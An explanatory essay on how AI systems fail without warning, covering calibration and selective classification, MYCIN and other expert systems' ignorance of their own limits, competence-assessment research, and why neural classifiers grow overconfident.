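# Failure without warning: whether AI systems know the limits of their own competence

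## What it means to fail without warning

An AI system fails silently when it gives a wrong answer and nothing about the answer suggests that it is less reliable than usual. The problem dates back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, and it also occurs in image classifiers, language models and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. These systems differ in how often their mistakes come with a warning, and researchers have done much work on producing such warnings and finding out when to trust them.

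*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) shows an image that a classifier got wrong. The image came from a clinical centre that was not in the classifier's training data. Two methods scored the classifier's confidence in its answer. One gave a low score, so a hospital using it could have set the case aside for a doctor. The other gave a high score, so the hospital would have had no warning of the error.

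The low score makes this a flagged failure, meaning the system would get the case wrong but declines it, refers it to someone else or marks it as doubtful. The high score makes it a silent failure, a wrong output with no sign that it is less reliable than usual. Readers from computer engineering may know "silent failure" in a different sense. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) uses it for a system that delivers no output at all, which a user will usually notice, and uses "unsignaled failure" for roughly what machine-learning researchers now call a silent failure.

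Both kinds of failure cluster beyond the system's competence boundary, the line between the inputs or tasks it handles reliably and those it does not. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for systems to identify cases beyond this boundary. These include cases the system was not designed or approved for, and cases within its intended use where its answers are unreliable. In the paper's example, a user gives a picture of an apple to a program that names bird species. A good program would report that it can find no bird, while one that can only choose among species will name a species anyway.

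Anyone can see that an apple falls outside the competence of a program that identifies birds, but much of the boundary is harder to see. The same program might do well on adult gulls and badly on young ones, though nobody chose that limit. The boundary also depends on how reliable the program needs to be, since one error in ten may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but is too many for reading X-rays.

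### A signal, and something that acts on it

A warning needs an internal signal that tracks error and a rule or person that acts on that signal. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a pair of functions. For an input x, the classifier m produces an answer and a scoring function g produces a number. The system gives the answer if g(x) reaches a chosen threshold and withholds it otherwise.

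A warning requires both a reliable confidence score and a response to it, and either can be missing. If a program writes a reliable score to a log file that nobody opens, its failures are silent in practice. An operator may also enforce a strict threshold on a score that is no lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which stops cases more or less at random. Avižienis et al. observe that the detecting mechanism can itself fail, either by missing a real fault or by raising a false alarm. Bungert and colleagues describe silent failures as cases that cause both the classifier and the confidence score to fail.

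Many applications decide automatically which predictions to accept. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes vision systems that accept their own confident predictions and abstain on the rest. No person reviews the accepted predictions, so safety depends on whether wrong predictions get lower confidence scores than correct ones.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

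A confidence score is a number a system attaches to an output to indicate how likely the output is to be right. For a classifier, it is often just the highest of the probabilities assigned to the possible classes. Engineers can also train a separate component to produce the score, or derive it from how closely the input resembles the training data. Jaeger and colleagues count all of these as confidence scores, along with anything else meant to separate failures from correct predictions. Their definition is looser because a distance from the training data is not a probability, but engineers can set a threshold on it just as well.

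When a confidence score is meant as a probability, we can test whether it is accurate. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the strict definition, which requires this match at every level of confidence. No finite test set can check every level, because too few answers will have any one exact score, such as 0.83.

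The usual measure therefore works with groups. Expected calibration error (ECE), which appears in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) and has since become standard, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out the common recipe. One divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and sorts the predictions into them. For each bin one computes the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and takes the difference without its sign. The final figure weights each bin by the number of predictions in it:

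ECE = sum over bins of (cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A value of 0 is perfect. The figure depends somewhat on the choice of bins. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) adds that bins of unequal size make some of the gaps noisier than others.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Jaeger and colleagues stress that calibration and ranking are independent, so scores can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse.

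### A thousand cases and a hundred errors

Take two systems that each face 1,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong.

System A attaches 90% to every answer. All 1,000 predictions land in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.90, so its ECE is (1,000 ÷ 1,000) × |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. It is perfectly calibrated but flags nothing. A threshold of 90% or lower lets every answer through, and a higher one stops them all. If the operator ignores the score and withholds 150 answers at random, they will include 15 errors on average. That leaves 85 errors among the other 850 answers, so the error rate is still 10%. The AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Ovadia and colleagues note more generally that a model can always return the overall frequencies and so give predictions that are "perfectly calibrated but uninformative".

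System B's confidence scores vary, and 80 of its 100 errors are among its 150 least confident answers. Withholding those 150 leaves 850 answers, 20 of them wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10% to about 2.4%.

Abstention is declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases a selective system answers, which is 85% in this example. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it answers, here 2.4%. The system lowered its error rate by abstaining on 150 cases, but it would have answered 70 of them correctly.

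| | System A, at a threshold of 90% | System B, least confident 150 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 85% |
| Silent failures | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged failures | 0 | 80 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 70 |
| Selective risk | 10% | 2.4% |

None of this would change if B's calibration were terrible. Suppose B assigns 99% confidence to each of the 850 answers and 95% to each of the 150. The larger group is right 97.6% of the time, so its gap is small. The smaller group is right only 46.7% of the time, a gap of 48 percentage points. Weighted by group size, these gaps give an ECE of about 0.084, far worse than A's ECE of zero. Anyone who trusted the 95% figure would be badly misled, but a threshold at 97% still separates the groups exactly as before, and B's AUROC is 0.86.

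B's calibration is also easy to repair. Relabelling its 99% scores as 97.6% and its 95% scores as 46.7% reduces the ECE to zero, and the same 150 answers still fall below the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot prove more generally that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot change which cases a system withholds at a given coverage, and so cannot change its selective risk. Relabelling cannot repair A, because A gives every case the same score, and raising or lowering that score would not rank the cases.

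Calibration is still useful. A buyer can use A's 90% to estimate how many errors a batch will contain, but not where they are. A doctor who has to weigh a 60% chance against the risk of an operation also needs that probability to be well calibrated.

### How the data can change

The arithmetic above describes 1,000 cases. It applies to the next 1,000 only if they are similar, and often they are not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on. There are several kinds, and a system that knows its limits should respond to them differently.

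*Changed inputs with the same labels.* The input looks different from the training data, but one of the labels the system learned is still correct. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that learned to tell apes from bears and is then shown breeds of ape that were absent from its training pictures. Blurred photographs and scans from another hospital's machine are other examples. A system may or may not handle such inputs well, but its confidence should fall as its accuracy falls.

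The same classifier may also be given a photo from a category absent from its training data, such as a meerkat or a house number. Neither "ape" nor "bear" is right, so any label it picks from its list is an error, and the only good outcome is for it to decline to answer.

Evidence may be missing even when the answer is a familiar one: the animal stands behind a tree, or the patient's record lacks the decisive test. Jaeger and colleagues treat missing evidence as a cause of ordinary error, not as a shift, which seems right for the occasional hidden animal. It becomes a shift when the pattern of what is missing changes. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) gives the example of a sudden change in clerical practice that makes medical records look different although the patients are as healthy as before. If the record stores an unrecorded item in the same way as a genuine "no", the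 input doesn't show that anything is missing. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) points to a common cause, which is that developers fill the gaps in their own data with measurements that won't be available when the system is in use.

Any warning that works by detecting unusual inputs can overlook missing evidence, because an incomplete record can look normal. Missing evidence also needs a different remedy. A better classifier might recognise an unfamiliar ape, but no classifier can read a missing test result, so the useful response is to ask for it.

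Distribution shift is also distinct from failure. A classifier can label a blurred picture correctly and mislabel one that closely resembles its training examples. An alarm that reacts only to unfamiliar inputs will therefore block some correct answers and miss some errors.

### Why silence can matter more than the error rate

A third system, C, might get only 50 of its 1,000 cases wrong but attach 95% confidence to every answer. Its error rate is half of B's, but a person who relies on it can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong. To find the 50 errors she must check all 1,000 answers, or 20 per error, which leaves her little reason to use the system. Otherwise she accepts all 50. With B she checks 150 answers, finds errors in about half of them, and is left with 20. If her checks are sound, B therefore leaves her with fewer errors even though it is less accurate.

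The errors that remain are also the least likely to be discovered later. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure "invisible" when the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. This definition depends on the user's behaviour, so an invisible failure is not quite the same as a silent one. People sometimes notice an error and let it pass, or overlook a warning. But someone who asks a system about an unfamiliar subject has little besides the system's own signals to go on, and a mistake that neither she nor the system flags will carry over into whatever she does next.

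The argument holds only if somebody can act on a flagged case. If a system abstains and no doctor, clerk or second system takes over, the patient whose scan went unread gains little from the warning. A system can also abstain too often. If it withholds all 1,000 answers, it has no silent failures, but nobody can use the 900 answers that were right.

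## Why expert systems did not know the limits of their knowledge

An expert system is a program that applies a human specialist's knowledge to one narrow kind of problem. Classic expert systems store this knowledge as if-then rules, which programmers and specialists write together over months or years. The best-known example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial blood infections.

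*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease who had to work in the same way. Yet it could give dangerous advice on a case outside its field, with no sign of doubt. The cause of this failure is easier to trace in MYCIN than in later learned systems because people wrote its rules and can read them.

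### From questions to a conclusion

MYCIN first asks the physician for basic facts such as the patient's age and sex, and then asks about suspected organisms, possible sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. The physician answers in single words or standard phrases, so the program does not have to interpret free English. As a result, it also receives no information about the patient beyond the answers to its questions.

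The rules work on those answers. Each rule has a premise, which describes a pattern of facts, and an action, which usually draws a conclusion. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) counts 450 rules in MYCIN, along with 500 to 1,000 separate facts, such as the drug that doctors usually prescribe for a streptococcal infection. For meningitis, the program needs about a dozen types of object with some 200 attributes between them, and each attribute can take between 2 and 100 values.

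*Meta-Level Knowledge*, by Davis and Buchanan, explains how a system of this type works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, the program collects every rule that draws a conclusion about its identity and checks each rule's premise against the facts. If a premise mentions a fact that the program has not yet established, establishing it becomes a new goal with its own rules. The program asks the physician for anything it cannot infer. It keeps searching after a rule succeeds because the rules are inexact and the designers thought it wiser to collect all the evidence.

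Davis and Buchanan illustrate the format with a finance rule, which they made by replacing medical terms with investment ones. The rule is that if a client's income-tax bracket is 50% and they follow market trends carefully, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the client should invest in high technology.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that the specialist attaches to a rule. A value of 1 means the conclusion is certainly true, −1 means it is certainly false, and 0 means there is no evidence either way. If the premise is itself in doubt, the rule counts for less. A rule of strength 0.8 whose premise has a certainty of only 0.5 contributes 0.4. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors, CF1 and CF2, as follows:

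combined CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports the conclusion that the organism is *E. coli* with a factor of 0.7, and another supports it with a factor of 0.3. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 to certainty, and the second closes 30% of that gap, so the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.79. The order of the rules does not affect the result. A third supporting rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.895, and a rule that counts against *E. coli* would lower it.

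### What the number leaves out

The figure of 0.79 measures how strongly MYCIN's rules support the conclusion that the patient has *E. coli*, given the physician's answers. McCarthy stresses that these measures of uncertainty are not probabilities, so 0.79 does not mean a 79% chance of *E. coli*. The figure depends partly on how many rules MYCIN's developers happened to write. Ten supporting rules with a factor of 0.3 each would bring the total to 0.97, which would be too high if several of them rested on the same observation.

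For the same reason, the figure cannot show that the rule base does not fit the case. Physicians could give identical answers for two patients with the same ordinary infection, even if one also had a condition that MYCIN's questions do not cover and that makes the usual drug useless. The program would match the same rules for both patients, combine the same factors and arrive at 0.79 both times. To produce a lower figure for the patient with the extra condition, it would need a question that reveals the condition and a rule that counts it against the conclusion, but with both in place the case would no longer lie outside the rule base.

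A low certainty factor can still be a useful warning. If a case matches few rules, or matches them only weakly, the total stays low and the physician can see that the program has little basis for its conclusion. The dangerous cases match the rules well but differ in some way the rules don't cover.

Buchanan lists missing rules among the sources of uncertainty in expert systems, alongside faulty data, faulty rules and an inaccurate model. The standard protection was redundancy. If several lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, losing one does little harm. This works when a single rule is missing from a subject the system otherwise covers well, but not when the whole subject is missing, because then there is no other line of reasoning to use.

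### Cholera, and a car with measles

The standard example of such a gap comes from McCarthy. A physician tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, and MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy writes that the antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, so the urgent treatment, which MYCIN omits, is to replace that fluid.

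McCarthy traces the problem to the program's ontology, the set of things about which it can hold information. MYCIN's ontology includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. Even patients are missing in a sense, because the program never compares one with another, which McCarthy says would make it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from experience. A program with this ontology can represent the goal of killing an organism but not the goal of keeping someone alive in the meantime. Tetracycline is a good answer by the standards in MYCIN's rules, so a check that relied on those rules alone would find nothing wrong with it.

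*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes the general pattern. Expert systems operate on a high plateau of competence until they reach the edge of their knowledge, where their performance drops steeply. People's performance drops too, but their plateau is much broader and the slope is gentler, because their specialist knowledge rests on layers of more general knowledge. An engineer who has never seen a particular circuit can still use general electronics or experience with the same manufacturer's other products, or try switching the device off and on.

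Their example is a hypothetical program for diagnosing skin diseases. Given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, it might conclude that the car has measles, because the age and the spots are both acceptable answers to a dermatologist's questions. The program would not ask whether the patient is alive, because its developers would never have imagined someone using it on an object.

Researchers called such systems brittle. McCarthy uses the word for two faults: the programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended, and they usually don't recognise their own limitations. The plateau describes how accuracy falls, not whether anyone is warned.

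In a 1981 inventory of what expert systems could and could not do, Buchanan, who had worked on MYCIN, listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" as a general weakness. He explained that the programs offered little guidance about whether a new problem was appropriate for them. The same was true of the tools engineers used to build the rule bases.

McCarthy's cholera patient is an anecdote, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's spotted car is an invented case. The three writers do not say how often physicians or engineers met such failures in practice, but their examples show how a program can fail without warning even when all its rules are correct.

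### What MYCIN did flag, and what it left to the physician

MYCIN did give some warnings. Buchanan writes that when a fact remains unknown, the program infers a best guess from the facts it has, but if too many are missing, it advises the user that not enough is known about the case for a reliable conclusion. This abstention flags some failures that would otherwise have been silent.

MYCIN also rejected words that were not in its vocabulary. McCarthy mentions Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. A physician who typed in the name of a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but would not be mistaken for advice.

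Both checks compare the physician's input with what the program already stores, either the facts it expects or the words it accepts. The cholera case passes both. MYCIN must have had the bacterium in its vocabulary, since it recommended a drug, and the physician had supplied the answers it asked for. But MYCIN was built for blood infections and meningitis, and neither check tests whether a case falls outside that scope, as cholera in the intestines does. Legionnaires' disease could also pass both checks if the physician did not yet suspect it. She would report the symptoms and laboratory results in terms MYCIN accepted, and it could only choose among the organisms on its list, just as a neural classifier must choose among its labels.

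McCarthy takes seriously the reply that the program may not need to recognise such cases because the physician will. He had asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers. Some said it would be if there were a way to keep the program up to date with new tests, diagnoses and drugs. Others said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it did not know its own limitations. McCarthy suspects that this stricter view comes partly from programmers' habit of assuming their users are idiots. A doctor can read the documentation, and a doctor with a cholera patient will presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to do it.

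The reply works well for cholera, because every doctor learns what MYCIN lacks in that case. It is less convincing for gaps in specialist knowledge. A physician consults MYCIN about antibiotics because a specialist knows more about them than she does, so she is poorly placed to notice that a rule about an unusual drug or organism is missing. MYCIN could explain its reasoning so that she could judge it for herself, but the explanation contains only the rules the program used, so it would not show her that one was missing. McCarthy leaves the question open and accepts that a program may need some common sense to be useful even in so narrow a field.

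### Rules about rules

If a program cannot detect its limits with rules about bacteria, an obvious step is to give it information about the rules themselves. This is meta-knowledge, a system's knowledge about its own knowledge, including its scope and gaps. Randall Davis put an early form of it into TEIRESIAS, a program that helped specialists build and correct the rule bases of systems like MYCIN. Davis and Buchanan describe the main purpose of meta-knowledge as enabling a program to "know what it knows".

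TEIRESIAS has a kind of meta-knowledge called meta-rules, which draw conclusions about other rules. For example, one meta-rule applies to pelvic abscesses when some rules mention the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae and others mention gram-positive rods. It gives evidence of strength 0.4 that the program should try the Enterobacteriaceae rules before the others. A meta-rule can also mark a set of rules as unlikely to be useful. For each goal, the system collects the relevant rules, uses any meta-rules for that goal to shorten or reorder the list, and then applies the rules that remain. Engineers could add further levels, such as rules about meta-rules.

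Meta-rules were meant to save effort. MYCIN could try every relevant rule, but an exhaustive search might be impractical with a much larger rule base. Davis and Buchanan say explicitly that meta-rules concern whether rules are useful, not whether they are valid. A rule that a meta-rule sets aside would probably have failed anyway, perhaps after a long computation. Davis and Buchanan argue that if someone writing a meta-rule knew when an ordinary rule was invalid, it might make more sense to add those conditions to the rule's own premise. Their meta-rules therefore help a program choose among the rules it has, but do not indicate when the right rule is missing.

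Rule models come closer to detecting gaps. A rule model is a statistical summary of a group of rules, such as all those that recommend an area of investment. It lists which attributes typically appear in the rules' premises and which tend to appear together. TEIRESIAS computes these models itself and updates them whenever the specialist adds a rule.

For example, when a specialist enters the rule about the client in the 50% tax bracket, TEIRESIAS compares it with the model. It finds that most rules about investment areas that mention the tax bracket and market trends also mention the client's investment experience, so it points out the omission and offers to write the missing clause. The specialist has already told the program that the client's experience is moderate, so it proposes a clause saying so.

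This does check for missing knowledge, but only against the existing rules. TEIRESIAS can detect that a new rule lacks a clause that similar rules have. If none of the treatment rules mentions fluid loss, the rule model that summarizes them will not include it either, and the next treatment rule will look complete without it. The check also runs only while a specialist is adding rules. When a physician later consults the finished program about an unusual case, the rule models do not warn her that it is unusual.

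TEIRESIAS handled unknown words better than MYCIN did, again because a specialist was present. When a new rule mentioned the company Georgia-Pacific, the program reported that it did not recognise the name, established that it was a stock, and asked on which markets it was traded and how risky it was. The knowledge base was then repaired. Like MYCIN's "unrecognized response", this worked only when the user typed a word that was not on the list.

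### A separate component that assesses competence

Around 1990, researchers in the European project REFLECT set out to build systems that could judge whether a particular problem was within their abilities. Bredeweg, who took part in the project, explains in *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour* (1992) that engineers who watch their system at work usually have a good understanding of why it solves some problems and fails on others, but the system itself has none. Given a problem outside its field, it "enthusiastically" starts work on a task at which it is certain to fail. The proposed remedy was to write down the engineers' understanding and add it to the system.

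CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes the design as having an object system, which solves problems in the ordinary way, and a separate meta-component, which contains an abstract description of the object system and reasons about it. The description leaves out programming details and covers the system's facts, the inference steps that use them, and the order in which those steps run. The designers hoped that engineers could add a meta-component to an existing expert system without rebuilding it, and could reuse the same meta-component elsewhere.

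The main example was OFFICE-PLAN, a system that assigns employees to rooms, which Karbach and Voß describe in *MODEL-K for prototyping and strategic reasoning at the knowledge level*. A research institute wants people on the same project to sit near each other, computers to be where people need them, and smokers kept away from colleagues who object to smoke. The program chooses which employees to place next and matches their characteristics against these requirements. Each match produces a constraint on the rooms they may occupy. The program then searches for assignments that satisfy all the constraints, filters the results, and repeats until it has placed everyone.

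Such problems are usually overspecified, meaning that no plan can meet every requirement. A plain constraint solver may discover this only after a long search, and may be unable to identify the conflicting requirements. Voß, Karbach and colleagues (1990) therefore designed a version that assesses the problem first. It looks for unsolvable parts that need a compromise and critical parts that it should handle early. Other modules estimate costs, assess missing or unreliable knowledge, and propose requirements to relax. If three people each need a private room next to the secretary and there are only two such rooms, this kind of system can report the conflict and ask the institute which requirement to weaken.

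Reinders, Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (1991) used the same office system to argue that the self-description should be separate from the problem solver and selective in what it covers. Karbach and Voß regard competence assessment as basically a diagnosis task, with the problem solver in the place of the patient.

Bredeweg spells out what such a diagnosis would ask in GARP, a program that predicts how physical systems behave. The assessor first checks whether the problem is intelligible to the program, both in its form and in its meaning. It then looks for what he calls knowledge conflicts, and tries to decide whether the program can cope with them. He proposes some rules for this, which he describes as tentative:

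| Conflict the assessor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The knowledge contains a contradiction | The problem is not solvable |
| Nobody has the missing knowledge, as in much of weather forecasting | Solvable if the program has a suitable method of reasoning with default assumptions |
| The missing knowledge exists elsewhere, such as an equation for the distance between planets | Solvable if the program has a suitable way to acquire it |

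This approach goes well beyond MYCIN's check for too many missing facts because it distinguishes between reasons for not knowing and connects each to a response. The assessor still has to identify the conflict, however. A contradiction between two requirements is visible in the problem statement, but the assessor can notice missing knowledge only if the description of the system includes a place for it.

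In the version of the office system that Karbach and Voß describe, each room has four attributes: its number, its size, the research group it belongs to and the equipment it provides. Suppose a new employee uses a wheelchair and some of the rooms are up a flight of steps. The program has nowhere to record the steps, so it cannot treat step-free access as a constraint. The assessor would find the problem consistent, with plenty of solutions, and the program might put her in a room she cannot reach.

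Missing data posed a similar problem. Many programs of the time relied on the closed-world assumption, under which anything the database does not state is false. Karbach and Voß let engineers suspend it for chosen attributes, so that a value could be true, false or unknown. In their example, the size of a room can be unknown, but whether two employees often meet cannot. If nobody has entered that two colleagues meet every day, the program treats them as not meeting often. The assessor could report missing data only where an engineer had decided in advance that a value could be unknown.

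According to CORDIS, the project produced several prototypes for competence assessment, reasoning under time limits, and replacing an unsolvable problem with a simpler one. Another combined several diagnostic systems into a more powerful one without changing the individual systems. In general, the existing programs needed little or no modification. These are the project's own claims, and the record includes no error rates or count of the unsuitable problems a prototype recognised. The claims are reasonable evidence that researchers could build a competence assessor and attach it to a working system, but they do not show how many silent failures it would prevent in daily use.

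### Why a hand-written self-model inherits its authors' gaps

In *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems*, Lecoeuche and colleagues (1996) still thought that expert systems were brittle, and offered their own explanation. They drew on an experiment in which Alan Schoenfeld asked people to construct a line parallel to a triangle's base that divides the triangle into two equal areas. Some participants had all the knowledge they needed but wasted their time on unpromising ideas. Others were not experts in geometry but avoided most dead ends by evaluating each idea before pursuing it. The experts went straight to the answer.

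In the paper's terms, the experts' knowledge is compiled, which means it already contains the directions for its own use. Expert systems also contain compiled knowledge, but they lack the experts' understanding of how and why it took that form. A rule may link a symptom to a drug but omit the medical reasons for the link and the conditions under which it holds. The program therefore cannot recognise a problem to which its reasoning does not apply.

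Lecoeuche and colleagues propose adding a competence assessment module to the expert system and the module that explains its conclusions. One part would monitor the system, and another would modify it when necessary. The monitoring could be internal, with one program observing another, or it could use feedback from users. They emphasize feedback because they define competence as an ability that someone else has established. They illustrate this with hedgehogs, which still roll into a ball when frightened, although this does not protect them from cars, because they do not learn from seeing other hedgehogs run over.

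The module remained a proposal. The paper describes its parts and a vocabulary for them, but reports no working version. According to the paper, rule-based systems might be especially hard to assess because their rules do not include the reasons behind them. It describes a competence assessment module as still "some way off" even for more suitable designs.

A more basic difficulty with hand-written self-models is that they can include only the limits their developers already know. MYCIN's developers knew that they had built the program for meningitis and blood infections. They could have caught McCarthy's cholera example with a single extra rule to decline any case in which the infection is confined to the intestines. The program failed without warning because nobody had given it this known limit, and a self-model is a good way to correct that kind of omission.

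An expert system's builders cannot describe a limit they do not know about in its self-model, for the same reason that they did not cover it in the rules. Before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease, nobody could have written a rule for treating it or a specific warning that MYCIN did not cover it. The builders could have added a general caution that new diseases may exist, but it would apply equally to every patient and so would not help a physician decide which ones to refer to a specialist.

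The rules and the self-model therefore tend to fail on the same cases. An assessor is most useful when its errors are independent of the system's, and the errors in two descriptions written by the same people in the same vocabulary are far from independent. Having another specialist write the self-model would help, since they may notice what the original team took for granted. Feedback from users, which Lecoeuche and colleagues recommend, can also bring in outside knowledge. But it usually arrives after a user has discovered a mistake, so it can help the system flag later failures of the same kind but comes too late for the patient whose case revealed the problem.

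### Broad knowledge as a rival remedy

Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to give the program much more knowledge of the world, rather than a description of itself. According to their Breadth Hypothesis, behaving intelligently in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They still attributed most of a system's power to detailed knowledge of its task, and did not think that breadth could replace this expertise.

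The car with measles shows why this might work. They say expert systems lack common knowledge, such as the fact that living things get diseases. A program that had this fact, and also the fact that cars are not alive, could detect the conflict with its diagnosis even if no dermatologist had written a rule about cars. The same general facts could expose many other absurd conclusions without programmers having to foresee each one, which is a considerable advantage over a list of known limits.

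Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had already announced a project to build such a store over the following decade. Cyc was to contain facts from encyclopedias, the common sense that encyclopedias take for granted, and methods for reasoning with both. Its format also protected more directly against misuse, because the knowledge base was to record which kinds of things can sensibly have each attribute. For example, if the entry for "susceptible to drugs" names bacteria, the program can flag an attempt to apply the attribute to enemy soldiers. Similar entries for diseases would rule out the car before diagnosis began.

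The obstacle was the amount of work. Buchanan cites Donald Michie's estimate that the rule base of one expert system grew by about two rules a week, once its builders had found and corrected the errors. INTERNIST, a much broader medical system, covered about 500 diagnoses, or some 30% of internal medicine, after more than ten years of work by a specialist and several colleagues. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that a writer can assume readers know many hundreds of thousands of things, perhaps a few million. At two entries a week, one team would need more than 9,000 years to enter a million. This comparison is crude because a simple fact takes less effort to enter than a medical rule. Lenat and colleagues also expected to work much faster by copying existing entries and using analogies to help edit them.

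The evidence for the hypothesis was thin at the time. Its proponents wrote that they would have called it the Breadth Principle if they had had as much hard evidence for it as for the value of specialist knowledge. They argued largely from the difficulties that other programs had without general knowledge, especially in understanding language. Those difficulties support the claim that flexible behaviour requires breadth, but they are weaker support for the claim that a broad system would recognise its own limits. The 1985 paper left reasoning by analogy to be tested by the performance of a future Cyc.

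A broader system may even give fewer warnings. MYCIN rejected the name of a new bacterium because it had no information about that organism. A system that reasons by analogy would instead work from a similar bacterium. This could give the physician useful advice that MYCIN could not have given, but if the resemblance were only superficial, she would get a plausible recommendation where MYCIN would at least have replied "unrecognized response". To avoid failing silently, the system would have to report that it had relied on an analogy and estimate how reliable that analogy was.

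## How a neural network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

A neural image classifier has no equivalent of MYCIN's check for unknown words. Its input is a grid of numbers, and any picture of the right size makes a valid grid, whether it shows a gull, an apple or random static. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's millions of numerical weights, adjusting them until the network labels its example pictures correctly. The network then uses the same weights to produce an answer and a confidence score for every new picture.

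### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a program that can name only gulls, terns and herons gives a picture the logits 2, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76. The program divides each exponential by this total to get 84.4% for gull, 11.4% for tern and 4.2% for heron, so it reports a gull with 84.4% confidence.

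The three probabilities add up to 100% for every picture, even one of an apple, because the formula divides all of the probability among the three birds and leaves none for "none of these". The closest the program can come to that answer is to give each bird a third, but it never trained on apples, so nothing in its training taught it to do this for them. An even split would also be ambiguous, since a blurred photograph of a bird could produce the same output.

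Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so only the differences between them affect the probabilities. If the three scores were −8, −10 and −11, there would be little evidence in the picture for any of the birds, yet the probabilities would again be 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding a fourth class called "other" helps only to the extent that the developers can supply pictures of everything else.

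### Why training keeps raising confidence

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its cross-entropy loss. For a single training picture, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss falls as p rises and reaches zero only if p is 1.

A network classifies a picture correctly as soon as the right logit is the highest, but the loss goes on rewarding a larger lead. With two classes the figures are as follows:

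| Lead of the correct logit | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

The answer is equally right in every row. Doubling all the numbers in the last layer doubles every logit, which moves each picture down a row without changing its label. Once a network gets all its training pictures right, enlarging its weights is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss further. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that in this situation no finite weights minimise the loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. In practice training stops long before then, but until it stops, larger weights continue to reduce the loss.

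The network will mislabel some new pictures. In those cases a wrong label has the largest logit, and larger weights increase its lead too, so a mistake made with 88% confidence becomes one made with 98% confidence. Training does not counteract this, because the network already labels every training picture correctly.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, followed this process in a 50-layer network learning to sort small photographs into ten categories. After the 150th pass through the training data, the average loss on separate test pictures began to rise. The whole increase came from pictures that the network misclassified, as it grew more confident in its wrong answers, while the loss on the others continued to fall.

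*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the historical source for the problem, compared a small, older type of network with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the small one. Late in training, the loss on test pictures got worse while the error rate improved from 29% to 27%. Developers might therefore not notice the problem, because anyone who chose the most accurate version of the network would also choose an overconfident one.

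Guo and colleagues linked poor calibration to deeper and wider networks, a technique called batch normalisation, and weaker penalties on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown that these factors cause it. The link with size may not be simple. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on simpler models in which adding parameters worsens calibration over some ranges and improves it over others.

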